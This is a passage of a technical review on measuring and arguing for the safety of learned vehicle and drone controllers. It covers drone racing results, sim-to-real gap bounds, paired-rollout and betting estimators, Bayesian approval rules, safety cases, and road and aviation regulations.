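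Showing that a car crashes less often than human drivers takes less road testing for common crashes than for fatal ones. A fleet would need to drive about 2.5 million kilometres (1.6 million miles) without a police-reported crash to show with 95% confidence that it has fewer such crashes than the average American driver. For fatal crashes, Feng and colleagues cite estimates from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. Neither Feng's team nor Apple's compared a simulated crash rate with the same driving system's crash rate on public roads, so there is no direct check on how well their estimates predict real crashes.

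Song and colleagues note that commercial robotaxis now operate in the United States and China. These vehicles' mileage is evidence about reinforcement learning only if their driving policies were trained with it. Waymo uses a learned simulator, but engineers can also use simulators for testing and for other kinds of training. Cruise's recall report did not mention reinforcement learning. This evidence therefore does not show that Waymo's robotaxis or Cruise's former fleet used a reinforcement-learning policy on public roads. The Gigaflow and Tartu policies were trained with reinforcement learning but have driven only in simulation.

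## Drones

Unlike the self-play driving policies, reinforcement-learning policies have flown real drones in races, in wind and among trees, and the crashes reveal faults that simulators leave out.

### Which part of the flight a policy controls

A drone's software works in layers. The lowest sets the power of each motor, often hundreds of times a second. The layers above it control how fast the drone rotates (its body rates), its tilt, its velocity and its route, which is a list of waypoints. A policy can replace one or more of these layers.

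Drones that use a learned policy usually also run conventional flight software. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, checks whether the motors may start (arming) and has modes for holding a position, landing and returning to the launch point. An outside program, such as a learned policy, typically sends its commands in Offboard mode. PX4 can leave that mode when a person takes over by remote control, or when a failsafe responds to a low battery, a lost signal or the drone reaching the edge of its permitted area (the geofence).

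| The policy sets | Conventional software handles | Events the policy can cause | Events it must survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power | Arming, modes, failsafes | Motors or sensors reaching their limits, loss of balance | Taking over in mid-air |
| Thrust and body rates | Also the individual motors | Extreme tilt, hard manoeuvres | Motors that cannot deliver the commanded rotation |
| Velocity | Also tilt and balance | Collisions, flight into strong wind | An inner controller that falls behind |
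| Waypoints | Also the flight between them | Geofence breaches, a low battery far from home | Interrupted missions |

Mode changes affect policies at every layer. Once PX4 leaves Offboard mode, an outside policy's commands no longer steer the drone. If the policy later regains control, the drone may be in a state that never came up in training. The quadrotor proofs described earlier covered five seconds of flight in a single mode, so they don't apply to mode changes.

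Failsafes can also exist in more than one layer. Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, describe a set-up in which the mission software reacts to a lost signal after 20 seconds and PX4 reacts after 60. The mission software therefore has 40 seconds to recover before PX4 intervenes. If the mission software waited 70 seconds instead, PX4 would always act first and the recovery would never run, even though each failsafe would work correctly by itself.

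The same paper lists two accidents that involved mode changes, though neither account mentions a learned policy. In 2020, unreliable GPS and compass signals made a drone switch from holding its position to holding only its tilt. The operator didn't notice at first, and the drone crashed. In 2022, a commercial pilot reportedly lost control of a drone after a mode switch, and the drone hit a crewed aircraft that was fighting a wildfire.

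### Racing against champions

In 2022, Swift became the first autonomous drone to beat champion-level pilots in head-to-head races. Kaufmann and colleagues described it in *Nature* the following year. A policy trained in simulation set the total thrust and body rates, the same commands that human racing pilots give. The drone estimated its position from a stereo camera, motion sensors and a neural network that recognised the gates. To correct for errors in the drone's observations, the team learned a model of those errors from real flights, using a motion-capture system that tracked the drone from outside. According to *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026), Swift won multiple heats and set the fastest time on an indoor track, with peak speeds of around 22 metres per second.

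Bahnam's team, from Delft University of Technology, raced a drone controlled by a small neural network at a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The rules allowed only one camera and motion sensors, with no external tracking. The network had three layers of 64 units and set the power of the four motors 500 times a second. The team trained it in a simplified simulator and randomly varied most of the drone's parameters by 40% to 50%. The drone flew two laps through 11 gates in 16.56 seconds, reached 28 metres per second (about 100 kilometres per hour) and beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament.

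The team trained several networks, from fast and risky to slow and cautious, and ran each 100 times in simulation. About 90% of these runs succeeded, and the average finishing times closely matched those of real flights. The simulated crash rates matched real flights less closely, because the simulator did not accurately reproduce errors in the camera-based position estimates.

Some real crashes happened when the policy's sharp manoeuvres exceeded the range of the drone's accelerometer, which measures at most 16 g. The policy could produce thrusts of up to 7 g, and vibration and noise pushed the readings past the limit. The software then misjudged the drone's position, and the drone hit a gate. Reaching the limit is a jump in the sense used earlier, because the accelerometer behaves differently from that point.

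For this case, the team added a rule that makes the software use the acceleration predicted by a model of the drone when the measured value differs too much from it. The network that won the time trial had crashed in two of four flights without this rule and completed all three flights with it. If the rule had made no difference, both crashes would still have fallen among the four flights without it 29% of the time. The recorded data provide better evidence, because when the team replayed a crash with the new rule, the software correctly traced the drone's path into the gate.

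### Why winning is weak evidence of reliability

In the time trial, each team had 15 minutes and only its fastest time counted. A drone that crashes on half its attempts has a 97% chance of finishing at least once in five tries, so a team can accept many crashes for a small gain in speed.

A drone can also win because its opponent fails. The official results of the knockout tournament give no finishing time for the human pilot in any of the Delft drone's three heats, or for the drone in the final. Placings also depend on how good the other entrants are. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a drone that took podium places at the same event, although its top speed in the time trial was only 43 kilometres per hour.

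The most reliable Delft network took about 23 seconds to complete the course and succeeded in 38 of 43 flights. That is roughly one failure for every three minutes in the air, and at 95% confidence the true failure rate could be as high as 23% per flight. Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of the failures to hardware or development work. The cause of each failure matters for judging the network, but a safety case for the whole drone must also count hardware failures.

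The drone also raced under narrow conditions. It flew indoors and had a map of the gates. It could not detect other drones, and in a race with four drones on the track, it flew into one of them.

### One policy for many drones

Racing policies usually suit one drone and one track. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, trained a single policy to control the motors of many different quadrotors, which are drones with four rotors. Their method has three steps:

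1. Generate 1,000 imaginary quadrotors with different weights, motors and other properties.
2. Use reinforcement learning to train a separate policy, called a teacher, for each one.
3. Train one small network to imitate all 1,000 teachers.

The final network has memory, which lets it infer what kind of drone it is flying. If the drone climbs faster than expected after a command, for example, the network can use less power next time. A policy without memory has to choose actions that are safe for the weakest drone it might control, which makes it unnecessarily cautious on a powerful one.

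The network has only 2,084 parameters, and the team flew it without retraining on ten real quadrotors that weighed from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. One had a flexible frame, which none of the simulated quadrotors had. The tests included wind, different propellers and hitting a drone with a tool while it was flying. Training the teachers took about 34 hours on one laptop.

These flights are good evidence that one policy can control very different machines, but much weaker evidence of how often it would fail on any one of them, since measuring that would take many flights of the same drone. The state used to estimate risk also has to include the network's memory, because two drones in the same physical state can receive different commands if their networks' memories differ. After a mode change, that memory could be out of date or empty. Eschmann and colleagues examined a related case by switching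 the policy on in mid-air, and report that it adapts to an unfamiliar drone within milliseconds.

### Placing obstacles to cause a near miss

Software testers look for failures in a drone's obstacle avoidance by placing obstacles around a planned route. They run the real flight software with a simulated drone and rank the tests by how close the drone came to an obstacle. ICST, a software-testing conference, and the SBFT workshop jointly organise an annual competition for programs that generate such tests. Entrants test PX4-Avoidance, a conventional program that steers by camera. The method needs only the drone's distance from the obstacles, so it would also work on a learned policy.

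A single simulation can take several minutes, according to *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025), which describes a competition entry that used a simpler simulator to choose promising tests. In 2026, each generator could run 100 simulations per mission. A test earns 5 points if the drone comes within 25 centimetres of an obstacle, 2 points within 1 metre and 1 point within 1.5 metres, averaged over three runs because the results vary. The score is then

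10 × average points / (number of obstacles² × flight time in minutes).

A test with two obstacles scores 10 × 5/(4 × 2) = 6.25 if the drone comes within 25 centimetres of an obstacle in all three runs of a two-minute flight. The same near miss with three obstacles would score only 2.8, so the formula favours tests with fewer obstacles.

Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, reduced the number of simulations with a neural network that predicts the smallest distance. They trained and used it as follows:

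1. Simulate 2,716 random pairs of obstacles along one straight flight, and train the network on the results.
2. For a new mission, choose a straight stretch of the route and rotate and shift it to match the training flight.
3. Generate many pairs of obstacles and keep those for which the network predicts a close pass. Then replace some of them to make the set more varied.
4. Move the obstacles back to the new route and run the full simulation.

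In 42% of 900 simulations on three missions, the drone came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle, compared with about 10% of the random tests used for training. This comparison probably doesn't isolate the benefit of the network, because the random tests all used the training flight. Two of the three missions cross the obstacle area more than once, which gives the drone more chances to pass close to an obstacle.

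The extra crossings also made the predictions worse. The network's typical error was 0.5 metres on the training flight, 0.7 metres on the mission with one crossing, and 1.4 and 1.5 metres on the other two missions. The threshold for a close pass is also 1.5 metres.

Shrinah and colleagues recalculated the scores of the 2026 entrants and added their own generator to the comparison. The overall score in the table weights close passes at 50%, the variety of the obstacles at 25%, and the variety of the resulting flight paths at 25%.

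| Generator | Close passes confirmed | Variety of flight paths in the three missions | Overall (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 43 of 56 | 4.1, 3.1, 3.1 | 5.50 |
| Shrinah and colleagues | 58 of 60 | 2.7, 1.4, 2.4 | 6.50 |
| TLQD | 21 of 60 | 23.3, 14.4, 39.6 | 8.25 |
| Surrealist | 21 of 53 | 1.0, 2.7, 4.3 | 9.75 |

TLQD confirmed far fewer close passes than the two leaders but produced much more varied flights. Twenty-one different near misses may be more useful than 58 similar ones to an engineer repairing the software. As with any search for failures, the figures are not failure rates. A pass at 1.4 metres also counts as a close pass, even though the drone hits nothing.

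In 73 of Shrinah and colleagues' 900 simulations, the drone had not finished its mission after 500 seconds. The scoring did not count these failures as dangerous, but a real drone that cannot find a way past an obstacle will eventually run low on battery.

### Repeating simulated failures in real flight

Developers can catch some simulator-specific behaviour before a drone flies. *E2E-Fly* (2026) trains a policy in one simulator, runs it unchanged in a second with more detailed physics, and also tests it with real hardware in the loop. Developers still need a flight to find out whether a failure seen in simulation also happens on the real drone.

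Chambers and colleagues did this for failures caused by mode changes. Their program, SaFUZZ, waits until a simulated drone reaches a chosen state, such as take-off. After a random delay, it switches the drone to another mode, as a human operator might. A decision tree then classifies the result as a pass, a failure or an invalid test.

In one set of tests, the operator switched to position-hold mode during take-off. The switch caused a failure in all 20 runs when it came within a second, in 13 of 20 when it came after one to five seconds, and in none of 20 when it came later. All the failures in the middle group happened while PX4 was still in its Stabilized mode, before it changed to Offboard. That group's 65% failure rate therefore depends on the delays the testers chose. In real use, it would depend on how quickly operators intervene, which is part of the operational profile.

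The team then tried to reproduce six simulated failures with real drones. Four recurred, but the two involving the geofence or failsafes did not. Six cases are too few to estimate what share of simulated failures also occur on real drones. The software under test was also conventional.

Some failures occur only in real flight. *HIFuzz* (2023), a study of how drones respond to human operators, describes a fault that disrupted about one in seven real take-offs for several months but never appeared in the simulator. Twenty real take-offs would have had a 95% chance of revealing it, while millions of simulated ones might have missed it. The study notes that race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first, may appear only in the real world.

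### SAFE-RL: questions for developers

Tests don't show whether developers have considered the right hazards. Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, propose a framework called SAFE-RL, which consists of 17 questions grouped under three goals:

- Readiness for the real world: whether training covered varied scenarios, whether the design suits the environment, and how the system adapts to the unexpected.
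- Risk management: how training reduces risk, which constraints prevent known dangers, how the system detects new ones, and what overrides the policy if it acts dangerously.
- Human control: whether a person can take over, what information that person sees, and whether the records are good enough to investigate a failure.

Developers have to give evidence for each answer. The team chose questions because safety cases start from the claim that the system is safe, which can encourage people to look only for evidence that supports it.

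One author wrote the first version of the framework. Two others, who had experience with reinforcement learning for drones, asked for more specific questions, and the team added five. An outside expert then suggested further changes. These three reviewers each applied the framework to a project of their own. Two of the projects involved drones, one on avoiding obstacles and keeping drones apart and the other on battery use and routes. The third involved small ground vehicles, although the abstract describes all three as drone applications.

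The developers gave very different amounts of detail when asked how to detect unfamiliar situations. The developer of the obstacle-avoidance system proposed measuring how far each observation lies from the training data, relative to the normal variation. If descent speed in training averaged 1 metre per second with a standard deviation of 0.2, a speed of 2 metres per second would be five standard deviations away and could trigger an alert. The developer of the route planner had no complete answer and assumed that the drone would already have some way to detect anomalies.

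SAFE-RL can reveal a gap like this before anyone flies the drone. But it does not measure how often a system fails, and it sets no standard for how good the evidence must be. A developer could give the same answers for a drone that crashes once in a hundred flights and one that crashes once in a million. Dearstyne and colleagues report no failure rates for the three applications. They also did not test whether teams that use the framework build safer systems, and everyone who tried it had helped write it.

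### Wind, ground effect, collisions and sensor loss

The amount of real-flight evidence varies greatly between hazards.

| Condition | Failures counted in real flight | Evidence from simulation or measurement only |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | Yes, indoors with fans | Policies tested in random simulated wind |
| Ground effect | None in these studies | Measured forces and tracking errors |
| Collisions with obstacles | Yes, in small numbers | Test-generation competitions |
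| Sensor loss | A few crashes, mostly unplanned | Simulated GPS and compass faults |

The best wind data come from Habel, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *GustPilot*, who flew a 50-gram drone through gates in the wind from fans. The policy set only the velocity, and a conventional controller kept the drone balanced and followed the policy's commands. The team compared two such controllers and trained a policy with each. One was a standard PID controller, which corrects the difference between the commanded and actual motion. The other, called INDI, also uses the measured acceleration:

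new thrust = current thrust + (wanted acceleration − measured acceleration),

where thrust is per kilogram of drone. If a gust pushes the drone sideways at 2 metres per second squared when it should be flying steadily, the controller adds 2 in the opposite direction. It needs no equation for the wind. It does filter out rapid changes in the sensor readings to reduce noise, so it responds less well to very brief gusts.

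Across 80 real flights, the average success rate was 94.6% with INDI as the low-level controller and 36.0% with PID. The low-level controller has such a large effect that a failure rate for the policy alone would mean little. The team trained the policy in simulation with one gate and one fan, but the real courses had up to six gates and four fans. The wind reached 3.5 metres per second, which is only a gentle breeze outdoors.

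Simulated wind tests can cover many more conditions. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (2024) checked whether navigation policies avoided buildings with at least 95% probability at five levels of random wind. At one level, testing the most important decisions first cut computing time by about 85%.

*aerial-autonomy-stack* (2026), which describes a drone simulator, lists ground effect, drag and rotor downwash among the aerodynamic effects that researchers usually try to correct for when they move from simulation to reality. Yang and colleagues measured how ground effect changes thrust, but a force measurement doesn't show how often a learned policy would land too hard. The drone-overtaking test described earlier provides no real-flight evidence about downwash either.

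Two learned navigation policies have collision records from real flights. In *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026), a drone crossed three indoor obstacle courses without touching anything in 14 of 17 flights. Both crashes on the densest course happened in cluttered spots, as did crashes in simulation. In *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025), a policy completed 20 real flights, 589 metres in total, without a collision, though its success rate in simulation was only 86%. The real flights may have been easier, since the simulated ones included a maze-like mine where the policy had trouble turning back. Twenty collision-free flights are also too few to rule out a real failure rate of nearly 14%, about the same as in simulation.

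Real-world evidence on sensor loss comes mainly from unplanned faults. The Delft racing drone had long camera cables that bent in hard manoeuvres and picked up electrical interference. In ten recorded flights, this corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images. The drone completed the course with half its images corrupted, because the software rejected bad measurements and relied on the motion sensors and the remaining good images. Two flights ended in crashes, one of them with a complete camera failure. In the other, 75% of the images were corrupted, and the drone flew more than 25 metres without a usable image, passing through one gate before hitting the next.

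## From a simulated failure rate to a claim about the real vehicle

A policy's failure rate can rise sharply outside the simulator it was trained in. Bianco, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation*, tested one drone policy in three settings. The drone, 38 centimetres wide and 10 high, had to fly through a 25-by-80-centimetre gap that swung like a pendulum. It succeeded in 99.3% of 1,000 runs in the training simulator, 81 of 100 runs in a more detailed simulator, and 8 of 10 real flights. The failure rate rose from 0.7% in the training simulator to about 20% in the other two settings. Ten flights give only a rough estimate of the real success rate, with a 95% interval from 49% to 94%.

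This difference between how the closed loop behaves in simulation and in reality is called the sim-to-real gap. It is a problem for any policy trained in simulation, whatever the training method. Bianco and colleagues, for example, computed directly from the simulator's equations how each change to the policy would affect the flight, instead of using model-free reinforcement learning.

A simulator can match a drone's motion closely and still predict the wrong outcome. *ASTER* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning policy that flies a drone with a load hanging from a cable. The drone's top speeds in real flight were within about 6% of the simulated ones, though a single loop took 1.34 seconds in real flight and 0.98 in simulation. Neither comparison measures how often the drone crashes. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) reports policies that flew through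 a series of gaps in simulation but failed in physical tests. The real and simulated states did not differ significantly after the first gap, yet the real drone failed at the second or third.

### How accurate the simulator would have to be

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Let d be this distance for simulated and real rollouts. Failure is one such event, so

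P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + d.

Suppose three million simulated landings without a failure put the first term below one in a million. If d is 0.001, the bound for the real drone is still about one in a thousand, and more simulation cannot lower it. A claim of about one in a million requires d to be about one in a million as well.

This condition is stricter than necessary. If the real drone always drifts a millimetre further than any simulated one, the two distributions have no rollouts in common and d is 1, even if every landing is safe in both. Engineers mainly need to know how often the outcomes differ.

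*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) first derives its bounds for an exact simulator and independent runs. It acknowledges that these assumptions never hold exactly, then constructs bounds that tolerate some deviation from them. Anyone applying these bounds still has to justify the size of the deviation they assume.

Another approach bounds the gap one step at a time. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) calculates, for each state and action, how far the model's prediction can be from the average next state, at a stated confidence level. A reachability program could use this bound to enlarge its reachable sets. But the calculation samples a finite number of states and requires a limit on how quickly the dynamics change between them, and no finite limit holds across a jump, as in the bouncing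 drone example.

### Correcting a simulated rate with real flights

Engineers can measure the disagreement directly with paired rollouts, in which the same policy faces the same conditions once in simulation and once in reality. Let Y be 1 if the real rollout fails and 0 if it does not, and let S be the same for the simulated one. With n pairs and N additional simulated runs, the estimate is

P(real failure) ≈ average of S over the N runs + average of (Y − S) over the n pairs.

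The second term corrects the simulator's bias, so the estimate is right on average even if the simulator is poor. If the pairs and the additional runs are independent samples from the operational profile, the variance is

Var(S)/N + Var(Y − S)/n.

More simulation reduces only the first term. The second depends on the number of real flights and on how often the two outcomes differ.

Suppose 300 of 10,000 simulated landings fail, or 3%. Another 200 landings are each run both in simulation and on the real vehicle. Five fail in both, five fail only in reality and one fails only in simulation. The real failure rate in these pairs is therefore 4/200, or 2 percentage points, higher than the simulated rate. Adding this difference to the original 3% gives a corrected failure rate of 5%. Its standard error is 1.23 percentage points, compared with 1.54 for the 200 real flights alone. Reaching the same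 precision without a simulator would take about 315 real flights.

A poor simulator can make the estimate less precise. If the same numbers of real and simulated landings failed but never under the same conditions, Var(Y − S) would be larger than Var(Y), and engineers would do better to ignore the simulator. They can reduce this risk by multiplying the simulated results by a weight. With the best weight, the variance becomes

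(Var(Y)/n) × (1 − ρ²N/(N + n)),

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes. If the two are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the simulations neither help nor harm. In the first example, ρ² is about 0.4, the best weight is about 0.8, and the variance falls by 39%.

The variance formula is misleading when failures are rare. Suppose all 200 pairs agree because every landing was safe. The observed variance of Y − S is then zero, so the formula gives an error close to zero. But if real and simulated outcomes differed in 1.5% of landings, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no disagreement in 200 pairs. At 95% confidence, the real failure rate could therefore be as much as 1.5 percentage points above the simulated one. The 200 safe real landings would have given the same bound without any simulation.

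To support a claim of one in a million this way, engineers would need about three million paired flights with no failure that the simulator missed. Simulation makes common outcomes easier to estimate, but engineers still need real evidence about the rare cases where the simulator and the real vehicle disagree.

### Savings on real robots and vehicles

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the weighted estimate to a car and a four-legged robot. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the unweighted estimate for a robot arm that moves objects.

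| System and measurement | Pairs | Correlation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at junctions: distance to the nearest vehicle | 138 | 0.995 | Variance 82.9% lower |
| Four-legged robot: error in speed | 200 | 0.07 | Variance 0.3% lower |
| Robot arm, policy trained on one object | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25% fewer real trials |
| Robot arm, general policy, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% fewer real trials |
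| Robot arm, general policy, three starting positions | 60 | −0.05 | None |

The four-legged robot is the only one of these systems that the studies identify as having a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and its simulator was almost useless for predicting individual results. Luo and colleagues fitted a small model to 50 of the 200 pairs to improve the predictions, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They could not reuse those pairs in the estimate, so the variance fell by only about 6%. They say the same improvement would otherwise take 38% more real tests, but this figure leaves out the 50 pairs used for fitting. When those pairs are included, the saving is also about 6%.

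The car's simulator reconstructed scenes from recorded drives, which may partly explain the very high correlation. The simulator might predict less well in scenes that nobody has recorded.

For the robot arm, Badithela and colleagues ran 20 simulations around each real starting position and averaged the results, because tiny differences in position could change the outcome. They calculated intervals valid for any number of trials, provided all the trials come from the same distribution of conditions. Their data met this condition only approximately, because the real trials used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, while the additional simulated objects came from a separate collection.

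Paired simulated and real trials are not always available. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict real results from many sources, including earlier versions of the policy and tests in other regions, then corrects the predictions with real trials held out from training. Bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. In driving and robot-arm tests, the method reduced the estimate's variance by up to 38.4%.

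All these studies estimate averages, such as a mean distance or task score. Luo and colleagues warn in *Sim2Val* that an average may miss safety problems that occur only under particular conditions, and they leave analysis of the worst outcomes to future work.

### Betting against a failure rate

The simulator's role can also be limited so that it cannot invalidate the result. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, test each possible failure rate with an imaginary bet. The method starts with one unit of money for each candidate rate r. Before every real trial, it uses the simulators' predictions to choose a stake λ. After the trial, it multiplies the money by

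1 + λ(Y − r).

If r is the true rate, the average value of Y is r, so the bet has no expected gain and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The method rules out every rate for which the money reaches 20 units, and the remaining rates form a 95% confidence interval. Engineers can stop after any number of trials, and the interval remains valid. An inaccurate simulator leads to poorly chosen stakes and a wider interval, but the 95% guarantee still holds if the real trials are independent.

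Even the best stakes require many trials. Because the money must never become negative, a failure-free trial can multiply it by at most 1/(1 − r). For a failure rate r of one in a million, growing the money from 1 to 20 takes about three million failure-free trials.

Chen and Weng give only synthetic examples. The related paper *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) uses bets to estimate how accurately a real robot arm places objects, but produces a single estimate instead of an interval.

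### A Bayesian rule for approving a controller

Engineers eventually have to decide whether to approve a controller. Jiang and Yang propose a rule for this, which they tested on the landing controllers described at the start. It requires a safe-landing rate p of at least 95%:

1. Before testing, treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This is the uniform, or Beta(1, 1), prior.
2. After s safe and f unsafe landings, give each value of p a probability density proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ.
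3. Calculate the probability that p is at least 0.95.
4. Approve the controller if this probability reaches 95%, reject it if it falls to 5%, and otherwise run another landing.

The rule allows no decision before 30 landings and stops after 100. Of 12 frozen controllers, it rejected nine within 32 landings, left two undecided and approved one. The approved controller had a 99% success rate and a 96.45% probability of meeting the requirement. These figures match 99 safe landings out of 100.

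Jiang and Yang say that this controller met the rule for approval after 74 landings, but no sequence of results would lead to a first approval at that point. With a uniform prior, the probability first reaches 95% after 58 landings if none fails, or after 92 if one fails.

Checking after every landing also gives a controller several chances to pass. A controller with a true success rate just under 95% would pass about 8% of the time, and one at 99% would pass about 79% of the time. Jiang and Yang did not measure how often their rule approves controllers it should reject.

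The tests involved no real hardware, so the 96.45% refers only to simulated landings under the conditions the simulation's designers chose. Applying the rule to real landings would require test results from real landings, but no new mathematics.

### When an estimate stops being valid

A failure estimate applies to one version of the system under one operational profile, and a new profile can change the failure rate substantially. Bianco and colleagues trained policies on stationary gaps and tested them, in simulation, on moving gaps. The success rate fell from 98.9% to 6.6% for the camera-based policy and from 100% to 31.5% for a policy that received exact positions.

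Engineers can sometimes correct for a new profile without more tests. In the earlier gust example, if the share of descents with gusts rises from 2% to 6%, the total crash risk rises from 0.00298 to 0.00694. This works only if testing covered both gusts and calm air and the risk in each has not changed.

Retraining produces a new policy, so results from the old one no longer apply directly. Further training can also make a policy less safe, as it did with Jiang and Yang's landing controllers. Updating other software on the vehicle can matter as much as retraining, just as the choice of low-level controller mattered in the fan tests.

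After an update, engineers can run the old and new versions of the controller through the same simulated conditions and count the cases in which only the new one fails. They may be able to run millions of these comparisons. But the new version may fly in states where the simulator is less accurate, so engineers need new flights to check whether the sim-to-real gap measured for the old version still holds. They also need new flights if they adjusted the simulator to match the original ones, because measuring the gap on those same flights would make it look too small.

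Dependent trials contain less information than their number suggests. Suppose a team makes 20 flights on each of ten days, and the outcomes of flights on the same day have a correlation of 0.2 because they share the weather and the battery. The 200 flights are then worth about

200/(1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 42 independent ones.

If none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 7% instead of 1.5%.

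Leaving a failure mode out of the simulator can make the simulated failure rate too low by as much as the probability of that mode. In the earlier example, a motor fails in about 8 of every million landings. If the simulator has no motor faults and every such fault causes a crash, the true failure rate is 8 in a million higher than the simulated one. Paired flights would almost never reveal this difference. Engineers have to find such modes through hazard analysis and then test them deliberately.

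### Building a safety case

A safety case links each piece of evidence to the claim it supports. Suppose engineers claim that the landing drone breaks its limit of 2 metres per second in at most one landing in 1,000. It could do so by hitting the parapet or by landing too hard. They might divide the permitted risk like this:

| Risk | Evidence | Upper bound per 10,000 landings |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the parapet | Proof that a shield prevents it if the position error stays below 10 cm; 30,000 flight records with no larger error | 1 |
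| Hard landing that also occurs in simulation | 10,000 simulated landings, none too hard | 3 |
| Hard landing that the simulator misses | 5,000 paired landings, none too hard in reality | 6 |

The bounds add up to 10 in 10,000, which is the claimed rate. Each holds with 95% confidence, so all three hold together with at least 85% confidence. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the limited number of simulated and real landings, since the proof adds risk only through its assumption about position error.

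Monitoring then tests the safety case while the drones are in use. A drone can abort a landing when its estimated position error approaches 10 centimetres, and engineers can count hard landings across the fleet. If 20 of the first 10,000 landings were too hard, the claim would almost certainly be wrong, because at a rate of one in 1,000 the chance of 20 or more is below 1%.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes projects that combined evidence in similar ways. One examined a robot arm for grasping space debris. The team wrote 20 requirements, checked parts of the design by proof, and used monitors to detect violations while the system ran. The monitors caught faults the team introduced on purpose. Tests on a physical rig also showed that some requirements that seemed satisfactory in simulation did not account for hardware limits.

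A second project was on a drone that inspects mines, where it has no GPS and may lose its radio signal. The team started from hazards such as collisions and explosions, derived safety requirements from them, and used a laboratory and a simulator to test the drone's automatic return to its launch point. A third, on an underwater vehicle that follows pipes, presented its argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that connects claims to evidence. The descriptions don't indicate that any of the three used reinforcement learning.

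Imrie and colleagues' paper on the delivery vehicle adapts AMLAS, a University of York method for building a safety argument about a machine-learned component, to reinforcement learning. AMLAS covers the component's safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. In reinforcement learning, much of the data comes from the simulator, so the argument also has to justify the simulator. The adapted method lets engineers return to an earlier stage when verification fails, as it did for the vehicle's close starts. SAFE-RL's questions can help engineers find gaps in such an argument, but neither method supplies the failure rate.

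### Road and aviation rules

Under the European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, manufacturers can use simulation as part of their evidence. They must show that their simulation tools are credible for their purpose, partly by comparing simulated results with physical tests. The regulation applies to the whole automated driving system, regardless of how its software was developed.

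The same regulation gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, and lets manufacturers justify a different measure. Showing directly, with 95% confidence, that a vehicle meets this limit would take about 30 million hours of operation without a death, or 1.5 billion kilometres at an average of 50 kilometres per hour. A manufacturer therefore has to rely partly on other evidence when it first applies for approval.

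ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 international specification for AI in road vehicles, calls for a structured assurance argument. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronic systems, and SOTIF (ISO 21448), which covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design is inadequate.

Under European and American guidance on the rules for large passenger aircraft, a catastrophic failure condition must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Most small drones come under separate rules that depend on the risk of the operation. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires more rigorous development and checking when the consequences of an error would be worse, but it assigns no failure probability to the software itself.

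DO-178C depends heavily on tracing each piece of code to a requirement. Engineers can trace the code that runs a neural network, but they usually cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement such as "do not hit the parapet". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addressed part of this problem in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The paper covers supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, but it leaves reinforcement learning to later guidance.

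### The dispute over numerical targets

These rules reflect a disagreement about whether a failure probability is meaningful for software. Some object that software does not wear out or fail at random. A frozen policy always responds to the same input in the same way, so it is either right or wrong in each situation. Others reply that the situations vary. If the policy fails in certain gusts, its failure probability is the probability of meeting those gusts, which is well defined once engineers specify the operational profile.

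A harder objection is that nobody can verify very small failure rates. DO-178C considers the available methods for estimating the probability of software errors too unreliable for the levels that aviation needs. Showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours by testing alone would take three billion failure-free hours, and the software, the aircraft and the operational profile would all have changed by then.

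Supporters of numerical targets can answer that a target is useful even when testing cannot confirm it. It forces developers to define what counts as a failure and specify the conditions of use. It also allows comparison with human drivers and shows how much of a safety claim depends on something other than tests. Without a number, two manufacturers could both call their vehicles "acceptably safe" even if one manufacturer's vehicles crashed a hundred times as often as the other's.

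The answer is convincing for rates that engineers can measure. Testing a claim of one failure in 1,000 landings takes thousands of flights, and later flights can refute it. For one in a million or less, the result depends mainly on how much weight engineers give to proofs, design reviews and experience with similar systems. Under Jiang and Yang's rule, for example, an engineer with a uniform prior would need about three million landings without a failure to approve a controller at one in a million. An engineer who was already 95% sure that the controller met the target would need none, apart from any minimum the rule imposed. The two could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether the other evidence justifies the second engineer's prior.
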